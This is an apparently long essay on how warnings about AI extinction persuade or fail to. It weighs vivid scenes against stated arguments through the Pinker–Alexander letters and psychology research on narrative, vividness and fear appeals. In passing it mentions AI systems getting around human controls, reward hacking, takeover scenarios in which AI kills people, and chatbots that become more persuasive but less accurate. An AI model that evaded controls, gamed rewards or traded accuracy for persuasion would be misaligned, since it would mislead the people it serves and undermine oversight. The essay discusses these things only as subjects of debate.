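Samuel's interviews contain good examples. Soares objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff would stop the car rather than discuss gravity risk. The image is strong if the cliff is there, which his critics dispute. Yudkowsky told her that superintelligence, if someone could make it safe, is humanity's only hope of colonising the galaxies. A reader might accept everything he says about the danger and not care about the galaxies. Samuel recommends picking the story apart, and she does the same to the reassuring story, which makes her article fairer than its headline.

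Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the policy research organisation RAND, argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI look quantitative but are "better understood as prophecies". In his view, every one of them depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He made this argument in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column that followed a public quarrel over AI researchers' warnings of extinction.

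The year before, Vermeer and his colleagues had examined three ways humanity might die out, through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and asked what each would require. They could not rule out extinction, but they found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could find a way that no RAND analyst has thought of. That may be so, but no study of known routes could count against that claim, which is Vermeer's complaint. His word "prophecies" is a little too sweeping, though, because researchers can test some of the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems get around the controls people put on them.

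### What a reader can do with premises

The research group AI Impacts published a list by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), which sets out each argument as numbered premises followed by selected counterarguments. (The group also surveyed people on how persuasive they found the arguments.) The entry closest to the campfire scene is the "second species argument":

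1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will essentially be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The list gives three counterarguments, each to a different part of the argument. The one about the first premise is that humans may owe their position to culture, the ability to store and pass on information, rather than to individual cleverness. This may not help humans much, since developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written down, but a reader at least knows what she would have to find out to test the premise.

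Another counterargument is that more intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. This challenges the second premise, which generalizes from the single case of humans. A defender could reply that dominance requires a level of ability that humans have reached and elephants haven't, but would then have to explain why an AI's advantage over humans should work like a human's advantage over an elephant.

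The remaining counterargument is that dominance need not mean extinction. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. Strictly speaking, this does not refute the argument, which concludes only that domination would occur. Readers of the campfire scene would not notice the distinction between domination and extinction, because domination and death happen together in it.

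A reader of the list can therefore accept that AI may come to dominate humans, doubt that it would kill them, and say exactly where she stopped agreeing. Someone who doubts Hoel's scene can say only that it seems far-fetched or that AI isn't like that. Readers can also improve a list. One commenter found the listed counterarguments consistently weak and supplied others, including that today's models already understand human motives fairly well because they learn from human writing. Another commenter worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained why very well, which suggests that a list of premises can leave out what actually convinces people.

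### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to stick to argument, even for two people who say they prefer it. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and continued to do so afterwards. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate, "anywhere, anytime", saying that Pinker had called people like him paranoid for long enough and should defend his position against someone who would push back.

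Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward zingers, and produce a result that depends on who buys tickets. He approved of betting but thought that people should bet on predictions they can verify, and that an audience vote measures only persuasion.

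Alexander (2026) agreed in his reply of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, saying that he had never proposed the debate in order to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he wanted to read Pinker's sentences to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each one. His 2017 essay had listed conditions for a productive debate, including mutual respect and no audience cheering snappy comebacks. By that standard, the debate he proposed was a symmetric weapon, as he more or less admitted.

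His request still has some merit, because a questioner who is face to face with someone can repeat an awkward question that the other person could ignore in a letter. Roberts's EconTalk conversation with Mowshowitz had this advantage without ending in a vote. Roberts could object to the first answer about the mice, so he got a better one.

The letters contain a real argument. Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to humans to superintelligence. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

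Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He also reviewed Pinker's record on AI. In 2022, critics had pointed out that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at such problems, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023, Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander also cited research on the general factor of intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Psychologists have found something similar in rats and primates, and Alexander says it holds for AI models too, since those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

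This is strong evidence against the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when people apply it to machines. Pinker has accepted part of it. According to a Chinese report on his letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he acknowledged that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how reckless companies would be in releasing them. But Alexander's reply doesn't address the time that experiments take. A system far more intelligent than any person could still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, which matters a good deal to how quickly it could take over the world. Alexander also says that progress will level off eventually and that nobody has a compelling argument for where. That is a sound answer to anyone who is sure it will level off below human ability, but it gives no reason to be sure that it won't.

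Readers can tell which of these points were answered because both men stated their claims separately and some of Pinker's were specific enough to be wrong. The tone of the exchange did not help. When Pinker wrote again on 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as his first heading. Under it he quoted the paragraph of *AI 2027* in which drones finish off people in bunkers and sailors in submarines. He added that Alexander's odds made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The vivid detail that helped *AI 2027* find readers also made it easy for Pinker to mock, and quoting that detail made the forecast look absurd without giving a reason to reject it.

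Pinker and Alexander disagree less than their letters suggest, and a combative exchange is a poor way to discover how much they agree on. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker worries mainly about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents, and he wants careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

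### Persuasion and manipulation

There is also an ethical case for leading with argument. When a speaker states his premises, a listener can reject one and keep her opinion, whereas a vivid scene can convince her without giving her anything to reject. On this view, persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement is manipulation, and it wrongs her even if the resulting belief is true.

Appealing to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a burning house frightens people but doesn't manipulate them. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions can be fitting or unfitting. Fear, for example, is fitting when it matches the danger. On his account, a speaker manipulates someone if he tries to move her away from the belief, desire or emotion that he himself considers right for her situation. In Shakespeare's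 *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by stirring up a jealousy that he knows is groundless. By this test, a message about AI is manipulative if the speaker wants his audience to believe or feel something that he privately thinks is unwarranted.

Hoel's essay mostly passes this test. He openly asks readers to panic and appears to think that panic fits the situation. He may fail on certainty, because the scene allows only one outcome, while he himself speaks only of a possible future. He would fail if he expected readers to come away surer than he is and counted on it. He has some defence, because the same essay includes his doubts about the thought experiments. Someone who shares those doubts but posts only the three sentences about the campfire has less defence.

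Noggle's test is limited because a sincere fanatic always passes it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, in *What Is Manipulation?* (2014), instead asks whether the influence leaves the listener with beliefs or emotions that fall short of what they should be, typically against her own interests. By Barnhill's standard, a sincere speaker can still manipulate. Whether the campfire is manipulative then depends on whether the fear it produces matches the danger, which depends on whether the comparison with Neanderthals is sound.

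People who defend vivid framing reply that nobody can speak without a frame. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between the same two responses to an epidemic depending on whether the descriptions count lives saved or deaths. A speaker has to use one description or the other. Even a plain list of premises has a frame, as in Grace and Young's second species argument, where the word "species" already implies a comparison with animals. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical essay in Prospect, argues that the real answer to the extinction warnings lies in how the AI industry has framed them and not in the probabilities.

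The reply is correct that every description leaves something out, but some descriptions still mislead more than others. A careful speaker can offer a second frame and see whether the conclusion still holds. This is easy in the epidemic example, because a listener can work out the deaths from the lives saved. In the campfire example, the listener would also need to hear about Cowen's dogs, but Hoel tells her only about the Neanderthals.

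### The faults of argument

Arguments can mislead too, especially long ones. In a passage that Cowen quoted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker accused people who worry about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding "one dubious assumption after another" in a chain of abstract reasoning. Each step can seem reasonable to a reader who has just accepted the one before.

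Simple arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose that a conclusion needs five premises, and that a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. She may feel that she has agreed with everything and still ought to think the conclusion probably false. (The conclusion could be true for some other reason, so 33% is only the part of its probability that this argument supplies.)

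A numbered list can also give a huge assumption the same space as a trivial one. The first argument on the AI Impacts list has three premises: humans will build AI systems that pursue goals, they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain power. The second premise contains the whole technical dispute about whether researchers can make AI safe, yet it takes up one line. But it is at least stated, so readers can dispute it. Alexander can point to the trophies when he disagrees with Pinker, and Newport can complain that Yudkowsky skipped a step, because people who make arguments accept that they should show each other their reasoning.

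A different worry is that numerical estimates of AI risk may be little more than guesses. Robbins quotes Pinker calling odds like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". Alexander's figure is 20% according to the Chinese report, 25% to 30% according to Robbins, and between one in five and one in three according to Pinker. Yudkowsky has said 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel that his was above 95%. Grace and Young report that the median estimate in various expert groups is often between 0.4% and 5%. They add that most of these groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and that none, as far as they know, has shown it for speculative events more than five years ahead.

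The five premises show how uninformative such figures can be. If a reader isn't sure whether to give each premise 60% or 90%, their combined probability could be anywhere from about 8% to 59%, and stating 33% would hide that range. Combining several arguments is no easier. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and hears two arguments, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the arguments are independent, she should move to four to one, or 80%. If the second restates the first, she should stop at two to one, or about 67%. Grace and Young warn that their ten arguments often overlap, so a reader who counts all ten as separate evidence will end up too worried.

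People usually defend numerical estimates by saying that words such as "may" are even vaguer. People who agree on the word may not discover how much their estimates differ until one of them wants to shut down the industry. The safety researcher who answered Newport gave the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within 20 years. Nobody knows the probability, but it is plainly between 1% and 99%, and people can try to narrow it from there. This is a good reason to give a range and explain where it came from, but it doesn't justify a figure as precise as 99.5%. Sceptics who call the risk negligible should also explain how they reached that view, because "negligible" is an estimate too.

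### Four points of disagreement

People who favour scenes and people who favour premises disagree about effect, durability, accuracy and risk. McKee and Lifland expect a scene to move people whom a list of premises would not. Defenders of argument expect a belief based on reasons to outlast one based on a mood, although a reader may well remember a scene long after she has forgotten the premises. Yudkowsky and Newport both caution that a gripping picture of the future is no more likely to be true because it is gripping. The two sides also disagree about how much speakers' credibility and public debate suffer when scenes turn out wrong or opponents learn to write more compelling ones.

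## Why stories can persuade more than arguments, and when they do not

Psychologists can test at least part of this disagreement. They have run experiments on persuasion since the mid-twentieth century, but for decades they studied speeches, essays and advertisements and largely ignored stories. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, complained that an authoritative graduate textbook with 2,800 references had no entry on how narratives persuade. Much of the best-known work since then compares a story with no story, or a frightening message with a milder one, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether stories persuade more than arguments.

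### Weighing an argument and getting lost in a story

Psychologists often distinguish two routes to persuasion. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about a message in light of what one already knows. When people are willing and able to do this, they take the central route, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on a cue or rule of thumb, such as how expert the speaker seems. Someone who checks Grace and Young's numbered premises for a false one is on the central route. Someone who worries about AI because famous scientists signed a statement is on the peripheral route, though he may be right to defer to them.

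Green and Brock proposed narrative transportation, a process separate from both routes, to describe what happens to a person reading a gripping novel. The reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all converge on the story. Green and Brock compared the reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with some of what he knew there, and comes back somewhat changed. A transported reader stops drawing on much of the knowledge that a reader who elaborates would bring to the message.

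Transportation, or absorption in a story, could change beliefs in several ways, none of which depends on whether the story is true. An absorbed reader is less likely to stop and argue with the story. A story can also feel like direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. And because readers grow attached to characters, they are more influenced by the characters' experiences and beliefs.

### The murder at the mall

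In the first three of their four experiments, Green and Brock gave students a nine-page story adapted from a bestseller about how people die. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death while she is at a shopping mall with her older sister. Afterwards the students rated their absorption in the story on a 15-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". They also answered questions about beliefs that the story implied but never stated, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised.

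Green and Brock split the students into a more transported half and a less transported half. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more transported half thought stabbings were more frequent, by about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another). The gap was about 0.3 in the next two experiments, with 69 and 274 students, though in the smaller one it was not statistically reliable on its own.

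This result fits McKee's point about availability, since a murder that comes easily to mind makes murders seem common. Green and Brock also cite a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter as evidence that a narrative format can change how likely people think an event is. But a single murder in a mall is almost no evidence of the national rate of stabbings, so the most absorbed students came to believe something the story gave them no good reason to believe.

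In the second experiment, Green and Brock tested for counter-arguing by asking students to go back through the story and circle any "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. They called this the Pinocchio task. The less transported students circled about ten or eleven passages on average, and the more transported ones about four. Absorbed readers had apparently stopped checking, but noticing false notes may also make it harder to become absorbed.

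The same doubt about cause and effect applies to the beliefs, since people who already thought the world violent may have been more absorbed by a story about violence. Green and Brock checked this with 50 other students, whose beliefs they had measured weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. They also tried to change absorption directly by telling some readers to imagine themselves as Joan, the older sister, and others to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old. The instructions made little difference. Several readers who were told to look for hard words said they had tried, but the story had drawn them in.

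Green and Brock's fourth experiment, with 258 students, used a less gripping story, in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe and neither kills the other for food. This time the word-hunting task did reduce absorption. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, students who read normally averaged 4.86, those given the task 4.65, and those who read an irrelevant story or none 4.50. This experiment is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because Green and Brock manipulated absorption themselves. It is not conclusive, because the students given the task also remembered the story slightly less well. When Green and Brock controlled for memory using a true-or-false test of the plot, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant when they used a different measure of comprehension.

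Green and Brock also told some students that the story was true and others that it was fiction. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made almost no difference to students' absorption or beliefs. Many readers of the murder story later misremembered the label. But in the fourth experiment, Green and Brock made students confirm that they had understood it, and the story still persuaded as well when labelled fiction as when labelled fact. This supports Yudkowsky's old worry about films and suggests that his and Soares's disclaimer about the Sable story may do little to limit what readers take from the story.

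Green and Brock measured how much people enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and found that it predicted neither readers' beliefs after the story nor the number of false notes they found in it. In research on arguments, people high in this trait respond more to the difference between strong and weak reasoning, but a story gives them no stated reasoning to evaluate.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to Hoel's scene, which has only three sentences and no named characters. The shortest story in Green and Brock's comparison was three pages long. Length alone did not help much, since a 20-page story written for experiments scored about 60 on the transportation scale, which runs from 15 to 105, while a ten-page classic about a sniper scored about 74. Plot also mattered, because the score for Katie's story dropped from about 74 to 62 when Green and Brock replaced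 the murder with a clown blowing bubbles who made her giggle. Transportation could therefore plausibly explain how *AI 2027* or the Sable chapters affect readers, but Hoel's scene is closer to an analogy than to a story in this sense. In a more recent review, Green and Appel (2024) also stress that absorption varies with the person, the text and the situation, and that it changes people "at least temporarily".

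More importantly, Green and Brock never compared their stories with an argument for the same beliefs. They showed that a story can change minds and that absorption is probably part of the reason, but a good essay on mall security might have been just as persuasive.

### Vividness without a plot

A scene can be vivid without being a story, and early experiments mostly failed to show that vividness alone makes information more convincing. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that concrete information influences people more than abstract information because people pay closer attention to it, think about it more often and recall it more easily. Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for a general effect of this kind, though vivid details may be easier to remember.

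The older idea has not gone away. According to *Beyond the Obvious*, several experiments did find that vivid information carries disproportionate weight in people's decisions. An argument with a co-worker, for example, is more vivid than the details of a company's benefits. Most people will recognise this from their own lives, which may be one reason the idea survives. (An argument with a co-worker comes to mind easily, after all.)

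Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, sought to explain why vividness often has no effect, sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. They proposed that a vivid message makes people think of more things connected with the subject. If those associations favour the speaker's claim, the message becomes more persuasive, and if they count against it, the message becomes less persuasive. When the two balance, vividness appears to have no effect. A series of experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* supported this view.

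The mouse comparison on EconTalk was vivid, but it reminded Roberts of how many mice there are, which hurt the case. Talk of robots that kill people has a similar problem with audiences who think of the *Terminator* films and treat the danger as entertainment. A speaker therefore has to consider what an image will remind each audience of.

Naming a person is another way to make a danger concrete. Psychologists have reported an identifiable victim effect, in which people tend to respond more to one named person than to a statistic about many, but its strength is disputed. Green and Brock's results suggest how it might work, because the more transported readers also rated Katie, the child in the murder story, more warmly. However, Katie was in every version of the story, so Green and Brock did not test whether one child moves people more than a thousand children do.

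A message's effect may also depend on who is in danger. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a frightening message shifted attitudes in the intended direction by 0.84 standard deviations when it threatened the listener's family. It had no effect when it threatened the nation, and it shifted attitudes in the opposite direction by 0.52 standard deviations when it threatened the listener himself. With fewer than 30 men in each comparison, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, they fit the strong results that Trippenbach and colleagues got with messages about children, and they are a reason not to assume that "everyone dies" must be the most moving claim because it includes everyone.

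### What people remember a day later

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions within minutes of a message, so they are of limited use to people who want the public to stay concerned about AI risk for years. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) measured beliefs twice and found that the effect of stories on beliefs faded more slowly than the effect of statistics.

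In a column for RIETI, a Japanese institute for economic research, the three economists described their main experiment, in which 984 people made guesses about three products. Each participant received a statistic summarising many reviews of one product, a story about another, and no information about the third. A story was a single review with some description of the reviewer's experience. Participants stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later, so Graeber and colleagues could see how much of each message's first effect remained.

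At first, the statistics moved beliefs more, as they should have, since many reviews tell a buyer more than one review does. But Graeber and colleagues report that after a day the effect of the statistics had shrunk by about 73%, and that of the stories by 32%. If a statistic initially moved someone's estimate by ten points and a story moved it by six, 2.7 points of the statistic's effect and about 4.1 of the story's would remain the next day. At these rates, a story has the larger effect after a day as long as its initial effect is at least 40% as large as the statistic's.

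In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, the economists report that people recalled stories more accurately than statistics, and that the stories' descriptive detail produced the advantage. In their account, the question about a product on the second day acts as a cue that brings back whatever memories resemble it. A story about a particular meal or journey has distinctive content that makes it easier to retrieve, while one set of numbers is easily confused with another. On this view, the statistic lost influence overnight because people couldn't recall it, not because they had reconsidered it.

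Beliefs based on a story outlasted beliefs based on statistics, contrary to what some people expected. This is slightly alarming because the participants remembered the weaker evidence and forgot the stronger. Someone who remembers one angry customer and forgets a thousand satisfied ones becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The experiment doesn't settle the question for AI, though. Statistics are only one kind of evidence, and a chain of premises may be easier to recall than a number because each step leads to the next. Arguments about AI takeover also can't rely on useful statistics about past takeovers, because none exist. The experiment used products, which arouse little passion, and lasted only a day. Graeber and colleagues also measured forgetting rather than resistance to counterarguments, so people might still abandon a belief that survived overnight the first time somebody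 argues against it.

### Fear with and without a way out

Many vivid messages about AI are also meant to frighten people. Psychologists have studied such fear appeals extensively, mainly in health campaigns, and some have suspected for 70 years that fear backfires. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions in 1953. Frightened people may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or forget and play down the threat.

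A later theory, the extended parallel process model, explains when this should happen. A frightened person can seek relief in two ways. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes danger control as taking steps against the threat, and fear control as managing the unpleasant feeling instead, for instance by rejecting the message. Her choice should depend on efficacy, her belief that a response exists, that it works and that she can carry it out. For example, a smoker has more reason to think about cancer, rather than change the channel, if he believes he can quit.

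In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this and several rival theories by pooling 248 samples with 27,372 people. People who received the more frightening message shifted in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations more than people who received a milder message or none. A typical person in the frightened group ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. In the studies that measured fear, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation, so they had a much larger effect on fear than on persuasion.

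Fear appeals that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one, so even those without one helped on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the strong theory that fear without a solution backfires, and found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm on average.

Individual studies varied widely around those averages. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, the frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low and an effect of 0.81 when it was high, as the theory predicts. But when Wurtele and Maddux varied efficacy in 1987, with 40 people per comparison, fear had its largest effect when the message contained no efficacy statement. In a 1954 study by Janis and Feshbach, fear appeals moved anxious people in the wrong direction by 0.68.

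*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a more recent failure, in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to convey the risks of disease, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps, as Kisielius and Sternthal would expect, the pictures reminded viewers of whatever they already feared might make children sick.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separates two kinds of reassurance that earlier researchers had usually combined. Response efficacy is the claim that the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the claim that the listener can carry it out. The paper pools 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and counts only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included the claim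 that the action works and 0.18 when they left it out. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no measurable difference (0.29 with the reassurance and 0.31 without).

Hoel's call to panic without a plan does unusually badly by this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares at least offer a response, a ban. If the health results carry over to AI risk, they would gain more from explaining why a ban could hold than from assuring readers that writing to a politician is easy.

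But these results may not carry over to AI risk. About 80% of the comparisons concerned health, where the person who acts is usually the person who benefits. No one can take the equivalent of a vaccine against superintelligence, and one letter to a politician changes very little. The closest category in Bigsby and Albarracín's data, environmental and social concerns, had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. That category contains just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable differences between topics. Still, expecting the full 0.29 from a message about AI is probably optimistic.

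Making a message more frightening may not help either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared moderate with high fear, and the extra fear made no difference on average (-0.05). An account of exactly how everyone dies may therefore be no more effective than a sober statement that people could die.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several predictions of terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues rely on when they argue that talk of extinction drives people away. The data supported none of these predictions. For instance, the theory implies that the word "death" should make a message more or less effective depending on whether the recommended behaviour raises or lowers people's self-esteem, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death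 had a smaller average effect than those that didn't (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error overlapped. Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right about extinction, which is a less familiar idea than lung cancer, but the research on health campaigns gives their argument little support.

Changed intentions do not always lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version of a tetanus flipchart made no difference. Bigsby and Albarracín note that a 2013 analysis by Peters and colleagues, which looked only at behaviour, found an average effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero.

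### Facts in bulk

The best recent evidence in favor of arguments comes from conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss political issues with AI systems that tried to change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of several instructions for how the AI should persuade. They counted the factual claims the AI made, which they called information density, and recorded each participant's attitude afterwards.

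For each set of instructions, the researchers calculated the average number of claims and the average attitude, then estimated how strongly the two were correlated across all the systems and studies. Conversations that were denser with facts were more persuasive. If vividness were the main source of persuasion, a chatbot that makes many claims should not be so persuasive.

Random assignment matters here because talkative or sympathetic participants might otherwise have drawn more facts from the chatbot and also been easier to convince. But instructions that produce more facts may also change other things, such as how confident or attentive the chatbot seems, so the comparison does not prove that the facts alone caused the difference in persuasion.

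The second finding is less favourable to argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues scored the claims for accuracy, the methods that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. They also checked this for two kinds of extra training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, and reward modelling, in which a second model scores possible replies so that the system can choose the best.

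In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, the participants may not have taken the central route, which involves weighing the arguments themselves. Somebody who hears two dozen claims in a few minutes can't check them, and may conclude that a case with so much evidence must be a good one. The amount of evidence is then a cue, like a speaker's white coat. Facts that nobody checks would work nearly as well for people who are wrong, so the chatbots' arguments lacked the main virtue of argument, which is to be an asymmetric weapon in Alexander's sense.

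Hackenburg's result is also compatible with Graeber's experiment on memory, where statistics were, too, more persuasive at first and stories became the more persuasive of the two only as people forgot.

### When each form does better

A good argument should do best with people who have the time and motive to examine it. Two comparisons in Tannenbaum's data suggest that a bad argument backfires with such an audience. Meijnders and colleagues found in 2001 that a frightening message had an effect of 0.47 with strong arguments and -0.27 with weak ones, though they found no such difference in a second experiment. Arguments, or at least facts, also do well when the decision follows immediately, as in a meeting or a parliamentary hearing, because nobody has had time to forget them.

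Stories persuade more than arguments when the audience wouldn't sit through an argument or would spend the time arguing back, and when the decision is not immediate. A story has to be well told and have enough plot to hold people's attention, so a scenario or a novel is more likely to persuade than an image in a speech.

The audience's existing beliefs seem to matter at least as much. In 1974, Smart and Fejer tried to frighten people away from drugs. Their message about marijuana had no effect on people who had never used it and, if anything, slightly encouraged those who had. Their message about a drug that didn't exist had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the collection. People had no experience of the invented drug and no opinions about it, so they had nothing to weigh against the warning. When Hoel wrote about Bing in early 2023, most of his readers were in roughly the same position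 with superintelligence. Many people now use chatbots every day and have formed a view of them, so warnings about superintelligence may be becoming less effective.

The effect of a fear appeal also depends on the action it recommends. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.43 against 0.21). This suggests that a frightening story is better for getting people to sign a petition than for sustaining a movement over years.

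Speakers can also combine stories and arguments. In an earlier version of their paper, Graeber and colleagues found that people recalled statistics better after being prompted to associate them with some context. A speaker with a sound argument could therefore give each important premise its own concrete case, as McKee does when he explains reward hacking with the mess in the closet. A listener who forgets the term can still recall the premise if she remembers the closet.

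## Experiments on AI risk messages

Researchers have run only a few experiments on messages about AI risk, and several are small or informal. Most don't compare stories with arguments. For instance, one compares a description of an individual victim with statistics, and another compares different wordings of the same articles.

### One victim or many

Tabi Ward's honours thesis, summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, comes closest to comparing a story with a drier treatment of the same subject. Ward and her colleagues recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person read one short text about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. The text either described an individual victim or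 gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted both versions with ChatGPT in mid-2023 and edited them to match in length and tone. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

Both versions raised concern, and the one with an individual victim raised it more. The difference of 0.06 (p = 0.016) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. If the scale ran from one to five, it would be 1.5% of the scale's range.

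The advice to "make it vivid" comes from a further analysis. Readers rated the victim stories as more vivid, and once the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the remaining difference in concern (0.02) was too small to distinguish from zero. (A caption in the summary reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.) But the researchers measured vividness and did not vary it experimentally, so readers may have rated a story as vivid because it frightened them.

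Ward's result differs from that of Graeber and colleagues, who found that statistics about products initially influenced people more than stories did. This may be because Ward asked how concerned people were, while Graeber's team asked them to judge quality. The identifiable victim effect may have more to do with feelings than with beliefs, in which case Ward's result provides little evidence about what readers believed.

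Three of the four topics concerned harms that had already been in the news. The fourth, a hypothetical story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the most compelling. That is encouraging for people who want to describe events that haven't happened yet, though everyone already understands how a nerve agent kills. The summary also suggests replacing a well-known thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells, with a passage about AIs that earn money, rent hardware and multiply into the billions. Neither has an individual victim, and Ward didn't test analogies, so her data don't support choosing one over the other.

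### Putting the reader in the story

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues made the reader the victim, whereas Ward's victims were strangers. Their two experiments were about cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI risk, but few people have experienced the consequences of those either.

They recruited 1,007 adults for the first experiment and 894 for the second, again through Prolific, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group spent six or seven minutes using an AI system to write a story about their own lives. The system wrote an opening based on what they had told it about themselves, and suggested the next few words whenever they paused. The second group read a story about the same issue written by experts. The third used the same system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards everyone answered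 questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy.

Writing a personal story made both issues feel closer than reading the experts' story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy attitudes were less consistent. Writing a personal story had a larger effect than reading the experts' story, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with irrelevant writing, its effect on attitudes was 0.10 for science funding, which could have been due to chance, and 0.67 for satellites.

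Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had more settled opinions about science funding. The topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted attitudes to it better. People who said they knew little about science funding did shift, by 0.32 compared with the experts' story, while the attitudes of those who knew more hardly moved. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the second experiment also used different attitude questions. It would also fit the strong effect that Smart and Fejer got by warning people about a drug that didn't exist.

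The participants' comments are at least as useful as the averages. In the science-funding experiment, the story's 14-month wait for a specialist was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A detail that helps one reader picture a scene can lead another to dismiss it, as Kokotajlo's team found when readers fixated on the year in their title.

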